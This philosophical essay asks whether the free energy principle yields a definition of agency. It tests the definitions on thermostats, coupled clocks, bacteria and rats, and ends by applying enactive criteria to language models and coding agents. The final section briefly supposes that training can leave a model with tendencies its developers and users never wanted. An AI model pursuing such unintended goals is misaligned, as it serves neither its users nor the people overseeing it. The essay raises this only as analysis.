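A reliable thermostat that logs every reading satisfies the first three premises as Friston and colleagues define them. Its internal path encodes what its boiler is doing, its calls for heat make the boiler behave as encoded, and the readings it usually gets count as preferred. Friston and colleagues accept that thermostats are on the same scale as people, but credit them with only a "weak sort of sentient behaviour", because a thermostat has a single degree of freedom for representing its surroundings and acting on them.

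Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss two pendulum clocks on a shared beam, like those Huygens described. The beam works as a Markov blanket because each pendulum affects the other only by moving it. If someone held the beam still, the clocks would not synchronise. Once they have synchronised, the position of one pendulum can be worked out from the position of the other. For example, if the pendulums always swing in opposite directions, the side one is on determines the side the other is on, giving 0.693 nats of mutual information. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore describe each clock as inferring the other.

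The clocks still do not satisfy premise 1. Kirchhoff and colleagues associate a pendulum's position with active states and its velocity with sensory states, in an "extremely broad sense" of both terms. An ideal pendulum has no other states that could encode a belief about what it is doing. Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so it can't be used to tell which clock is the agent and which is the environment.

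A bacterium seems more like an agent than a thermostat does, but the case for calling it a strange particle is weaker. *Escherichia coli* "runs" along its present course while conditions improve, and "tumbles" into a random new direction when they get worse. Friston and colleagues expect noise to average out in large things, but a bacterium is tiny, and Corcoran and colleagues mention the "inherently noisy signalling pathways" of such a creature. The derivation requires a particle's sensory history to determine its internal history, and in a bacterium this noise prevents that.

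A rat that plans its route to food is the clearest agent of the four, but it may not be a strange particle either, because its movements are noisy and its spinal cord may send signals about motor activity directly to its brain. The definition includes the logging thermostat, excludes the bacterium and may exclude the rat. Anyone who doesn't want to call a thermostat an agent has to reject premise 4. The rat also suggests that a system can be an agent without being a strange particle.

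### Mere and adaptive active inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues deal with the clocks by distinguishing "mere" active inference, which the clocks perform, from "adaptive" active inference. In the adaptive kind, a system chooses among actions by the free energy it expects from each. This requires a model with temporal depth, which covers the future consequences of its possible actions. In their view, only adaptive active inference makes a system autonomous. They imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam. Such a pendulum would search for a beam whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum, and would need a model that included other pendulums.

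One of their reasons for the distinction is weak. They say that the clocks are not autonomous because what a clock does next depends only on its present state, which leaves it "enslaved" by the here and now. But this is true of any physical system if its present state is described completely. A rat's memories and plans are part of the present state of its brain. The rat differs from the clock in what its present state represents, which is again the point about temporal depth.

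Kirchhoff and colleagues also argue that living things need temporal depth. A creature that can't swim has to stay away from the river, they say, so it must be able to infer what would happen if it fell in. But by their own account, such creatures come to avoid the river because some of their relatives drowned and natural selection favoured those that stayed away. An inherited aversion to the sight of water would keep their descendants safe without any model of drowning. Survival therefore shows that a creature's behaviour suits its surroundings, but not that it foresees anything.

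They add the odd suggestion that an adaptive system ultimately aims to become like a pendulum, in a world so predictable that the system has nothing left to decide. If so, a free-energy minimiser chooses among actions only until it no longer has to. Their example is the sea squirt, which supposedly eats its own brain after finding a permanent home, though Corcoran and colleagues call the story an exaggeration.

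### Planning as the dividing line

Corcoran and colleagues compare three imaginary creatures. The simplest is modelled on *E. coli*, though they stress that the real bacterium is much more complicated. It expects to find food at its receptors and compares its current prediction error with the previous one. It runs if the error has fallen and tumbles if the error has risen. It is "locked in a perpetual present" because it can't remember where it has been or tell a real decline in food from a brief fluctuation.

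Another creature has an internal clock and a model with several levels, whose higher levels track slower changes. If the fluid gets cold and thick every night, the creature can learn to slow down beforehand. It also sticks to its routine on an unusually cold morning, because it treats a single departure from the pattern as noise. It prepares for the future but cannot compare different possible futures.

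The most sophisticated creature models what would happen under different courses of action, including ones it never takes, and chooses among them by expected free energy. Suppose food concentrations along a path are 5, 4, 3 and then 9. The simplest creature may turn away at the first drop. A creature that knows about the rich patch can compare crossing the poorer stretch with staying where it is, and set off even though food will be scarcer at first.

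Corcoran and colleagues use this capacity to compare possible futures to define cognition, not agency, and they call the simplest creature an agent too. As a test for agency, it would be too strict in some cases. Someone who catches a falling glass acts skillfully, but probably without comparing possible futures. The test would also be too lenient unless it required the comparison to control what the system does. Otherwise it would count a navigation app as an agent for comparing routes, even though the driver steers the car.

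The test must also examine the mechanism, because any conservative particle can be described in terms of expected free energy, whether or not it plans. Friston and colleagues say they were "deliberately vague" about how far into the future expected free energy extends, so that it can cover both the largely reflexive movement of cells towards chemicals and the curiosity of animals that look far ahead. This makes their account very general, but it leaves out the difference that Corcoran and colleagues consider decisive.

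### Agents as things worth treating as agents

Dennett describes the intentional stance as predicting a system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and goals, whereas the physical stance uses its physical state and the laws of nature. For example, the easiest way to predict a good chess player's move is to ask which move is best. On this view, something is an agent if one can predict its behaviour well by taking the intentional stance.

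*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses diagrams to express the contrast between the physical and intentional stances. A causal graph, which shows what affects what, can represent the physical stance. An influence diagram can represent the intentional stance because it also marks some points as decisions and others as the utilities those decisions serve.

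The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes provides a good test of how well the intentional stance works on thermostats. In his LessWrong post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater, which comes on only when both call for heat. If one is set to 18 °C and the other to 21 °C, the room will stay at about 18, because above that temperature the first stops calling. If either could switch the heater on alone, the room would stay at about 21. Both answers are easy to work out by thinking about the switches, and someone who thinks of the thermostats as predicting 18 and 21 still has to do that to find out which prediction will come true.

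The intentional stance therefore adds little for a thermostat and nothing for the clocks, whose motion follows from mechanics. It helps somewhat with the bacterium. Saying that the bacterium is looking for food predicts its general drift towards food, but not when it will tumble. The stance helps most with the rat, because someone who knows that the rat is hungry and has learned the maze can predict its route without knowing anything about its neurons.

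### Agents as things that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock minimizes the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

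Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30.

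An experimenter now swaps the probabilities for the cheese, so that going left succeeds 70% of the time, and gives the mouse many trials to learn. Left would also become the better choice if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice got so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four. If the mouse changes its rule in response to such changes, its movement is a decision and the cheese is its objective. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, a set of such experiments is enough to identify which variables are decisions and which are objectives, so experiments can test whether an influence diagram is correct.

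A thermostat behaves differently in a cold room and a warm one, but it follows the same rule in both. If its heater starts to cool the room, it keeps following that rule, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. However, its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count the training of an AI system by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy that results. In their view, much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that made it.

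The same reasoning applies to a bacterium, the simplest creature that Corcoran and colleagues consider. If the chemical it swims towards became poisonous, the bacterium would keep swimming towards it, though its descendants might evolve to avoid it over many generations. The bacterium would therefore be an agent only when taken together with its evolution. The clocks would not be agents, because changing the beam would alter how the pendulums move but not the mechanical laws they follow. The rat would be an agent if it could find out about the change.

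This test and the planning test can give different results. Byrnes imagines a lizard that learns by reinforcement to go to warm places when it is cold and cool places when it is hot. If someone swapped the warm and cool places, the lizard could learn a new rule by trial and error, so Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent even if it never compared possible futures. An animal that planned every journey on an inborn map it could never revise would pass the planning test but fail this one, because it would keep choosing a blocked tunnel.

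Kenton and colleagues also object to definitions based only on what a system actually does, because a rock of the right size would satisfy them. The first three premises of the sufficiency argument have the same fault. They rely on the probabilities of a particle's paths under its actual dynamics, not on what it would do if its actions had other effects, so the heating system with the cooler still satisfies them.

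### Agency as curiosity plus control

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) gives a formula for agency that combines curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity rewards a system for seeking out situations that its model predicts badly. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that the system could achieve between its next few actions and what it senses afterwards. It is high when the system has many options and each has a reliable effect. For example, if a room warms up with probability 0.95 when the boiler is on and 0.05 when it is off, a controller that chooses once whether to turn the boiler on has an empowerment of 0.495 nats. With a perfectly reliable boiler, it would have 0.693 nats.

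Kapelko measures agency by working out which reward the system behaves as if it were maximising, putting this reward and that of an ideally curious and empowered agent on a standard scale, and measuring the distance between them. This makes agency a matter of degree, with no threshold for being an agent.

A thermostat has some control over the room but never acts to increase it, so it should be far from the ideal. The clocks have no alternative actions, so their empowerment is zero. The bacterium has two options and doesn't seek novelty. The rat should come closest because rats explore. But Kapelko holds that behaviour which doesn't affect curiosity or empowerment isn't an agent's behaviour, and attributes it to a "mesa-optimiser", a part of the system with its own goal. A rat that returns to the same reliable food every evening would then not be acting as an agent, although most people would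 see this as an ordinary case of pursuing a goal.

The formula also has a sign problem. Kapelko says an agent minimises a weighted sum of the terms, but minimising empowerment would mean giving up control, so the weight on that term would have to be negative. Kapelko concedes that the definition "rests on rather weak formal grounds". The definition also treats noise differently from expected free energy. A system that sought prediction errors could watch random static forever, because static always produces them. Expected free energy does not reward watching static, because static does not change beliefs about hidden causes.

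The table applies each test to the four cases.

| Test | Logging thermostat | Pendulum clocks | Bacterium | Planning rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a strange particle? | Yes | No | No, too noisy | Uncertain |
| Does it do adaptive active inference? | No | No | Yes, if all living things do | Yes |
| Does it compare possible futures? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the intentional stance help? | Barely | No | Somewhat | Yes |
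| Would it adapt to new effects? | Only with its designers | No | Only with its evolution | Yes, if it can learn of them |
| Is it near Kapelko's ideal? | Far | Far | Far | Nearer, when exploring |

The tests' results vary least for the clocks and most for the bacterium. The thermostat does better than the rat on only one test, whether the system is a strange particle.

### The debate about Byrnes's objections

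Byrnes objects to the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain, but accepts that the cortex makes predictions and learns from its errors. Since the principle is a tautology, anything that follows from it also follows from its starting assumptions, which Byrnes summarises as homeostasis and bodily integrity. This gives a way to check claims about what the principle implies. For example, the claim that it implies that organisms plan would be refuted by a simple system that keeps itself stable and intact without planning. The simplest creature described by Corcoran and colleagues is such a system.

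Defenders reply that a framework is meant to be general, because generality gives researchers one vocabulary for systems whose inner workings they don't know. They add that control theory is better suited to engineered devices than to brains. They also see no need to choose between active inference and reinforcement learning, since Friston and colleagues treat maximising expected reward as the special case in which an agent has nothing left to learn. These are good reasons to use the framework, but a vocabulary that applies equally well to thermostats and people doesn't by itself explain how they differ.

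Byrnes's most relevant objection is that the literature blurs two senses of "prediction". A weather computer produces a signal now that resembles a later signal, which Byrnes calls explicit prediction. A thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature only in the sense that it tends to bring one about. This description is clear enough to use, although defenders have complained that Byrnes doesn't define the terms. The distinction shows that premise 1 is ambiguous, because a belief that an observer can read off a thermostat's log need not be a prediction that the thermostat makes. Explicit prediction isn't enough for agency either, since the weather computer doesn't act on its forecasts.

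Another objection is that failed predictions and failed actions can't be learned from in the same way. The input shows what a failed prediction should have been, but nothing shows which action would have worked in place of a failed one. Byrnes concludes that changing predictions to fit the world and changing the world to fit predictions need at least partly different algorithms, and that treating them as one process hides this. Defenders of active inference answer that perception and action depend on each other, so it makes sense to study them together. They can also answer the objection for bending an elbow, because the spinal reflex already connects each error to the right muscle. But no reflex connects hunger to a particular supermarket, so Byrnes's objection still applies to the choices people usually have in mind when they talk about agency.

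Some supporters of active inference concede that the free energy principle alone is not a theory of agency. In the derivation, the internal path over some period encodes beliefs about what happens outside and what the particle does during that same period, whereas a goal concerns the future. Extending the period into the future doesn't solve this, because the encoded beliefs depend on the sensory path, and future sensations haven't arrived yet. Extrapolating from present rates of change works only for the near future, as the example of the swinging hand showed.

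Friston and colleagues extend the account to the future by treating sensations that haven't arrived as uncertain and using expected free energy to find the most likely "path into the future". This is a sensible way to build a simulated agent, but it adds beliefs about the future that the derivation didn't supply. One can accept this addition and treat active inference as a separate theory, inspired by the free energy principle, that assumes preferences and a way of choosing among actions. The theory would then apply only to systems that have both, and experiments could check whether a given system does.

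### Replies open to a defender

A defender can accept that thermostats are agents and say that agency comes in degrees, as Friston and colleagues' "weak" sentience and Kirchhoff and colleagues' "rudimentary" agents both suggest. The thermostat is then no longer a counterexample to premise 4, but the defender needs a scale, and depth of planning, ability to adapt and distance from Kapelko's ideal would rank some systems differently. The lizard that learns by trial and error ranks high on ability to adapt but low on depth of planning. Even if agency comes in degrees, a thermostat might have none, just as pure water has no saltiness although soups vary in how salty they are.

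Another option is to say that being an agent means being usefully describable as one. Friston and colleagues lean this way when they write that strong or weak sentience depends on how one particle, such as a person, makes sense of another. Corcoran and colleagues leave open whether the free energy principle is itself a kind of intentional stance. This reply suits the "as if" language, but it replaces premise 4 by making agency depend on usefulness instead of the loop. A thermostat can have the loop even when calling it an agent isn't useful, so the loop would not be enough for agency.

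The defender's best option is to strengthen the loop. They could require that the system itself use its beliefs about its actions to choose between alternatives, and revise those beliefs when its actions start to have different effects. The rat meets this requirement, but the thermostat, the clocks and the simplest bacterium-like creature don't. Premise 4 is much more plausible with this loop than with the original one. But the free energy principle doesn't guarantee that any system has the stronger loop, so researchers would have to look for it in each case. Some machines would also have it, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that compared routes and learned when a door had closed, although nothing is at stake for the robot if the floor stays dirty. Some philosophers would therefore say that an agent must also maintain itself and have norms of its own.

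## Whether an agent must also maintain itself and have its own norms

A robot vacuum cleaner may compare routes and learn from its mistakes, but its owner has to charge it, repair it and care whether the floor is clean. In the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats mind as continuous with life, this dependence is a reason to deny that the robot is an agent. A bacterium is an agent on this view, even if it can't plan, because it keeps rebuilding itself and would stop existing if it didn't.

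### Three conditions for agency

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the source of its interactions with them, and act by its own norms. The logging thermostat fits the definition of a strange particle but meets none of these conditions.

A strange particle has a Markov blanket, so an observer can separate its inside from its outside, but the definition doesn't require the particle to make or repair that blanket. To meet the condition about marking itself off, a system has to make the separation itself. A cell does this by building its own membrane and patching it when it tears. A factory made the thermostat's casing, and an engineer decided to count the boiler as part of the system.

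An agent and its surroundings always affect each other, so being the source of interactions can't mean that influence runs only one way. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) described this condition as an agent's ability to change how it is linked to its surroundings. An animal that grows a thick coat in autumn, for instance, changes how strongly the cold affects it. The thermostat changes the temperature of the room, but not how its sensor responds or how much heat its boiler gives out. Some strange particles could change how they are linked to their surroundings. The simulated eye changes what can reach its retina whenever it moves, so the definition of a strange particle allows this kind of asymmetry but doesn't require it.

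The lack of noise in a strange particle does not rule out self-regulation. The particle's starting state and sensory history determine what it does. But an animal's coat may likewise thicken because the days get shorter, and the animal is still regulating its own exposure to the cold.

The definition of a strange particle is weakest on norms. Friston and colleagues treat typical sensations as preferred ones, so the heating system with a cooler in place of its boiler counts as preferring the cold. But a bacterium that drifted into fatally cold water would be failing even if every bacterium around it did the same, because of what it needs to live, which the definition leaves out.

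### Systems that fall apart unless they keep working

Enactive writers trace such needs to the way living things are organised. A cell's enzymes make its membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and both wear out. If half of a cell's proteins broke down each day and the cell stopped replacing them, less than 1% would remain after a week. A thermostat, by contrast, can sit unused for a week and still work. Enactive theory calls a system autonomous if its processes support one another in a closed network and would run down without that support. A network can be closed in this sense and still exchange material with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gives off waste.

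Friston claimed in 2013 that this kind of self-production, known as autopoiesis, follows from his analysis of systems with a Markov blanket and a steady state. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that a thing can persist without producing itself. A crystal keeps its shape after it has formed, but it doesn't keep producing the processes that formed it. Friston's mathematics assumes that the blanket exists, and it doesn't require the system to regenerate anything once it reaches its steady state.

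Di Paolo and colleagues also doubt that a Markov blanket describes how organisms stay distinct from their surroundings. Bacteria destroy invading viruses with an immune system inside the cell, and gravity and radiation act on the interior directly. A defender could count every molecule that radiation hits as a sensory state, but then much of the cell's interior would belong to its blanket. They concede that the disagreement depends partly on how one defines inside and outside, and that further work might resolve it.

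Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) argues that the usual order of explanation is backwards. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) describes her argument as follows: a blanket seems to explain an organism's autonomy only because someone has already relied on that autonomy to decide where the blanket goes. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses an earlier paper in which Nave stresses that organisms constantly replace their material. If a biologist tracked a fixed set of molecules from someone's skin, those molecules would soon be shed as dust, and the biologist would have to know how the organism is organised to know which molecules to track next. This is a strong objection to using blankets to discover organisms, but a weaker one to using them to model organisms already identified.

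### Organisms that change what counts as their states

Organisms also develop in ways that a fixed model can't follow. A model of how an infant's muscles work together in crawling does not generate the pattern needed for walking. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that in such cases both the variables that describe the organism and the laws that relate them change. In a steady state, however, the probability of each state stays constant. They conclude that organisms can't both be in a steady state and have this kind of history. They consider this conflict more serious than the one about boundaries.

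Clark has suggested treating an insect's whole life cycle as its way of minimising free energy. That seems reasonable for a butterfly, since caterpillars have turned into butterflies for millions of years. The same approach is much less plausible for learning to drive, which a person usually does once and nobody did before there were cars. Di Paolo and colleagues object that if a whole human life were a steady state, everything people do would be statistically routine.

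Part of this dispute is about what counts as a system's rule and what counts as its state. Raising a thermostat's set temperature from 18 °C to 21 °C changes its rule if we count the set temperature as part of the rule, but only its state if we count the set temperature as a state. We can describe a lot of learning in the second way, by treating the strengths of the connections between neurons as states that change slowly. This lets us keep the assumption of fixed laws but not the assumption of a steady state, because someone who has learnt to drive doesn't go back to how they were before.

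Di Paolo and colleagues acknowledged that the conflict might disappear if a new version of the principle didn't require a steady state. The path-based version doesn't require one, and it can describe a trajectory that never returns to where it began. But it still starts with a fixed list of states, sorted into four kinds. When a blind person gets used to a white cane, the cane arguably moves from the external states to the sensory ones, and the equations don't describe that change.

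Critics of the principle haven't solved this problem either. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish three kinds of change that a model of an organism might need: to the probabilities that link its variables, to which variables depend on which, or to the list of variables itself. They think open-ended agency needs the last kind, but admit they have no complete mathematics for it.

### Adding autonomy to the free energy principle

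Some defenders accept that the principle can't distinguish organisms from other things on its own. van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, start from what they call the pebble challenge. A pebble has a boundary and stays within a narrow range of states, so the principle seems to apply to it as much as to a plant. Friston and Klaas Stephan had replied in 2007 that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. That reply excludes the stone but not a candle flame, which also burns fuel and keeps its shape. van Es and Kirchhoff therefore propose to express the enactive notion of autonomy in the principle's own terms. If this works, biologists could use the principle to describe what is special about organisms, but they would be relying on autonomy to tell organisms from pebbles.

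Kiverstein and colleagues sketch how such a description might work. They give each process in a cell its own Markov blanket. One process supports another if its active states keep the other's sensory states within the range the other needs. If every process both gives and receives such support, the network as a whole maintains itself. They describe this case as informal and leave building actual models to future research.

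The sketch captures mutual support better than it captures the risk of falling apart. Suppose two thermostats in adjoining rooms each help to warm the other's sensor through the wall. Each keeps the other's readings in the usual range, which counts as support in the sketch. If someone removed one, the other would record colder readings but wouldn't decay. A model of a cell would have to add that a process ceases to exist when it stops getting the right input, and a blanket doesn't supply that condition.

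On the question of history, Kiverstein and colleagues agree with Di Paolo and colleagues that organisms adapt by moving into new patterns of activity. They reply that a system that balances exploration against its goals will do this too, because it has to be metastable, meaning it moves between patterns without settling permanently in any of them. But a system can move between patterns it already has without acquiring a new one, just as someone can alternate between walking and running without learning to swim.

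They also argue that models based on the principle are idealisations, so an organism can violate the models' assumptions for a while and still satisfy them on average. They give the same answer to Aguilera and colleagues, whose calculations suggest that the principle fits only systems with an unusual symmetry between perception and action. This is a sensible defence of an approximation, but Di Paolo and colleagues had already pointed out that if the assumptions fail just when an organism is adapting, the principle isn't universal and another theory has to explain what happens then.

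Kiverstein and colleagues cite, as a proof of concept, Tschantz and colleagues' simulated bacterium, which learns to find food. They say the bacterium uses changes in its free energy as feedback on how well it is doing and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. They don't claim that it maintains a body. They propose instead that artificial agents could get norms from habits, because a habit can sustain itself somewhat as a metabolism does. For example, the stability of the neural and muscular processes behind someone's habit of drinking morning coffee depends on the person continuing to drink it.

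### An organism that expects to be ill

Hohwy (2020), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, looks for norms in the system's own model. Like the 2026 book, the paper begins with what it means for a self-organising system to exist. If a system tends to visit only states 17 to 21, state 87 is surprising under its model, and the system will last only if it turns back from such states. Hohwy concludes that existence entails "surprise-minimising agency".

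The system can't directly determine which states are surprising, because that would require averaging over countless copies of itself in every possible state. It therefore uses its free energy to correct itself, which it can compute without external supervision.

This argument uses "agency" in such a weak sense that a marble in a bowl would count as an agent, because it also rolls back towards its usual position. Hohwy sets aside debatable cases such as tornadoes and discusses only systems that people ordinarily credit with learning and norms.

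The argument works better as an account of norms for inference. For example, if the shivering animal with equal variances gets a reading of 35 and still believes 37 instead of 36, it is wrong by the standard of its own model. But this standard applies only once the animal has a model. It doesn't show that the states the model makes probable are good for the animal.

Suppose a person with a chronic illness has been ill on 80% of days and expects this to continue. A medicine would reduce this share to 10%. The table gives the expected free energy of each choice in nats. The patient can always tell whether they are ill, so the ambiguity term is zero and the expected free energy equals the risk term.

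| Choice | Preferences match past experience (ill 0.8, well 0.2) | Preferences favour health (ill 0.1, well 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the medicine | 0 | 1.36 |
| Take the medicine | 1.15 | 0 |

If the patient prefers whatever is typical for them, refusing the medicine scores better than taking it. The patient correctly expects to be ill, but that is no reason to stay ill.

A defender could answer that illness threatens survival, so a system that expected to be ill wouldn't last. That is true of some illnesses, but others cause pain for decades without shortening life. Someone who has had such an illness since birth also has no healthy past to set the standard. The defender could instead appeal to what is typical of the species. This gives the right answer for most patients, but the norm then comes from other people's bodies rather than the patient's own model.

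One can also separate preferences from expectations, as van Oostrum and colleagues do. The patient can then expect illness and want health, which gives the sensible result in the right-hand column. But preferences then ground the norm instead of expectations, so one still has to explain where the preferences come from.

Evolution is the obvious source of an agent's norms. The philosophers Walter Veit and Heather Browning objected in 2022 that supporters of the free energy principle neglect evolution and haven't given a convincing account of how minimising free energy relates to fitness. A Pacific salmon, for example, stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies. A salmon that stayed at sea might live longer among familiar sensations, but it would leave no offspring. One can say that salmon expect to swim upriver, but natural selection explains why they have that expectation. Fitness doesn't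 determine what is good for an individual either, since spawning increases a salmon's fitness but kills it.

The enactive account also has trouble explaining why a stable illness is bad for the patient. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that a system either produces itself or doesn't, so self-production alone can't make one way of living better than another. Enactive theory therefore adds adaptivity, the capacity to detect and reverse trends that would end in death. But a stable illness that brings death no closer involves no such trend. Norms based on habits don't help much, because by those norms smoking is good if it sustains the smoker's habit, and Kiverstein and colleagues themselves say that self-sustaining habits can harm the organism. Self-maintenance may explain why dying is bad for an organism, but explaining why this illness is bad for the patient probably requires mentioning how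 it feels.

### Variables that a system makes for itself

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, ground agency in a loop between small-scale events and larger variables that the system generates for itself. In a bacterium, huge numbers of molecular events add up to a few signals, such as the level of the protein CheY-P. That level controls the rotation of the flagella, the filaments the bacterium swims with. Horibe and Suzuki call the step from molecules to signal "internal coarse-graining" and the signal's control over the parts "downward causation". By this they mean that the signal restricts what the parts do, without overriding the laws of physics. The cell itself responds to these variables, though a scientist could describe it using quite different ones.

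Horibe and Suzuki add two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between what a system anticipates and what happens, and it gives the system something to correct. The external gap is the difference between how the system works and an observer's model of it.

The internal gap between anticipation and outcome allows them to count sick organisms as agents. On their account, the body in chronic fatigue anticipates demands for energy that it can't meet, and a person with anxiety goes on predicting threats despite repeated evidence against them. In both cases the organism still regulates itself, but unsuccessfully. This is a good way to distinguish a sick organism from a rolling stone. It works less well for a patient who expects to be ill and is ill, because that patient has almost no such gap but is still an agent.

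The external gap is harder to apply. When *E. coli* gets warmer, it turns down the genes it uses for respiration, apparently because warmth usually comes before a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. According to Horibe and Suzuki, a fixed model of the bacterium's goals could not predict such reorganisation. But the change took generations, so it is evidence about a lineage, not about any single bacterium. Similarly, a bacterium passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency only when it is considered together with its evolution.

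Horibe and Suzuki also say that the bacterium would be no less of an agent if a perfect model left no gap in predicting its behaviour. In their view, agency depends on whether the system generated the constraints on its behaviour or a designer imposed them, so the gap is at most a sign of where the constraints came from.

López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasise repair more. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates the structures that control its own processes, and goal-directed if it favours conditions that keep it going. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in response to possible futures, using an internal organisation it produced itself. It is open-ended if it can change what it senses, what it does and what counts as success. A system may have some of these properties without the others. Timing matters in this theory because a cell's parts act and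 decay at different rates, and the cell must replace each part before it fails.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose ways to test for these properties. One index measures how much of a system's machinery for turning signals into action the system makes or maintains itself, with each part weighted by its importance for survival. If a parasite has three such parts, weighted 3, 2 and 1, and its host supplies the last, the parasite scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The thermostat scores 0 because a factory made all its parts. To test for agency, an experimenter would also disturb the internal states that seem to encode possible futures, and check that this impairs the system's actions more than comparable damage elsewhere does. López-Díaz and Gershenson call these measures preliminary and say that none is sufficient alone. Researchers would apply Markov blankets and active inference only after identifying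 an organisation, as ways to describe it.

The emphasis on who makes the parts is open to question. A pacemaker is made in a factory and controls a vital process, so having one would lower a person's score on the index without reducing their agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson can rightly reply that the rest of the body still regenerates itself, but the example shows that a system can use a part for its own purposes without having made it.

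### Language models and long-running AI agents

Both papers apply their criteria to language models. A model that answers a single prompt writes its answer in small pieces and takes each piece as input for the next, so its output affects its input. But nothing outside the computer has to change, so the loop of action and sensation is missing. A long-running AI agent has that loop, because a program carries out the model's instructions and gives it the results. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs a test, reads the error message and edits the file again. It can also compare plans and change its approach when a command stops working, so it comes much closer than a thermostat to the strengthened loop that a defender of active inference could require.

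Horibe and Suzuki find both halves of their loop in language models, which compress their input into internal states that constrain what they do next. They still deny that these models are agents, because developers adjust those states to fit training data and human ratings. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that a trained model doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, sensors or standards of success. They allow that it could be part of a larger system that did, but then the larger system would be the agent.

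Running the coding agent for longer doesn't answer these objections. If it fails, its user may be disappointed, but the underlying model is normally unchanged and ready for the next task. A user could make self-maintenance its task by instructing it to keep its own server running, but the instruction would still come from the user, and technicians would still replace broken parts.

The objection about where a model's goals come from is weaker than the objection about maintenance. Evolution and upbringing shape people's goals too, and people still call those goals their own. Training can also leave a model with tendencies that neither its developers nor its users wanted and that serve neither group. An external origin therefore doesn't show that a system only serves other people's goals. But a goal that serves nobody else isn't necessarily good for the system that pursues it, and on the enactive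 view, something must also be at stake for the system itself. Developers may replace a model that works badly, but that doesn't give the model such a stake, any more than replacing faulty kettles gives kettles a reason to boil water.
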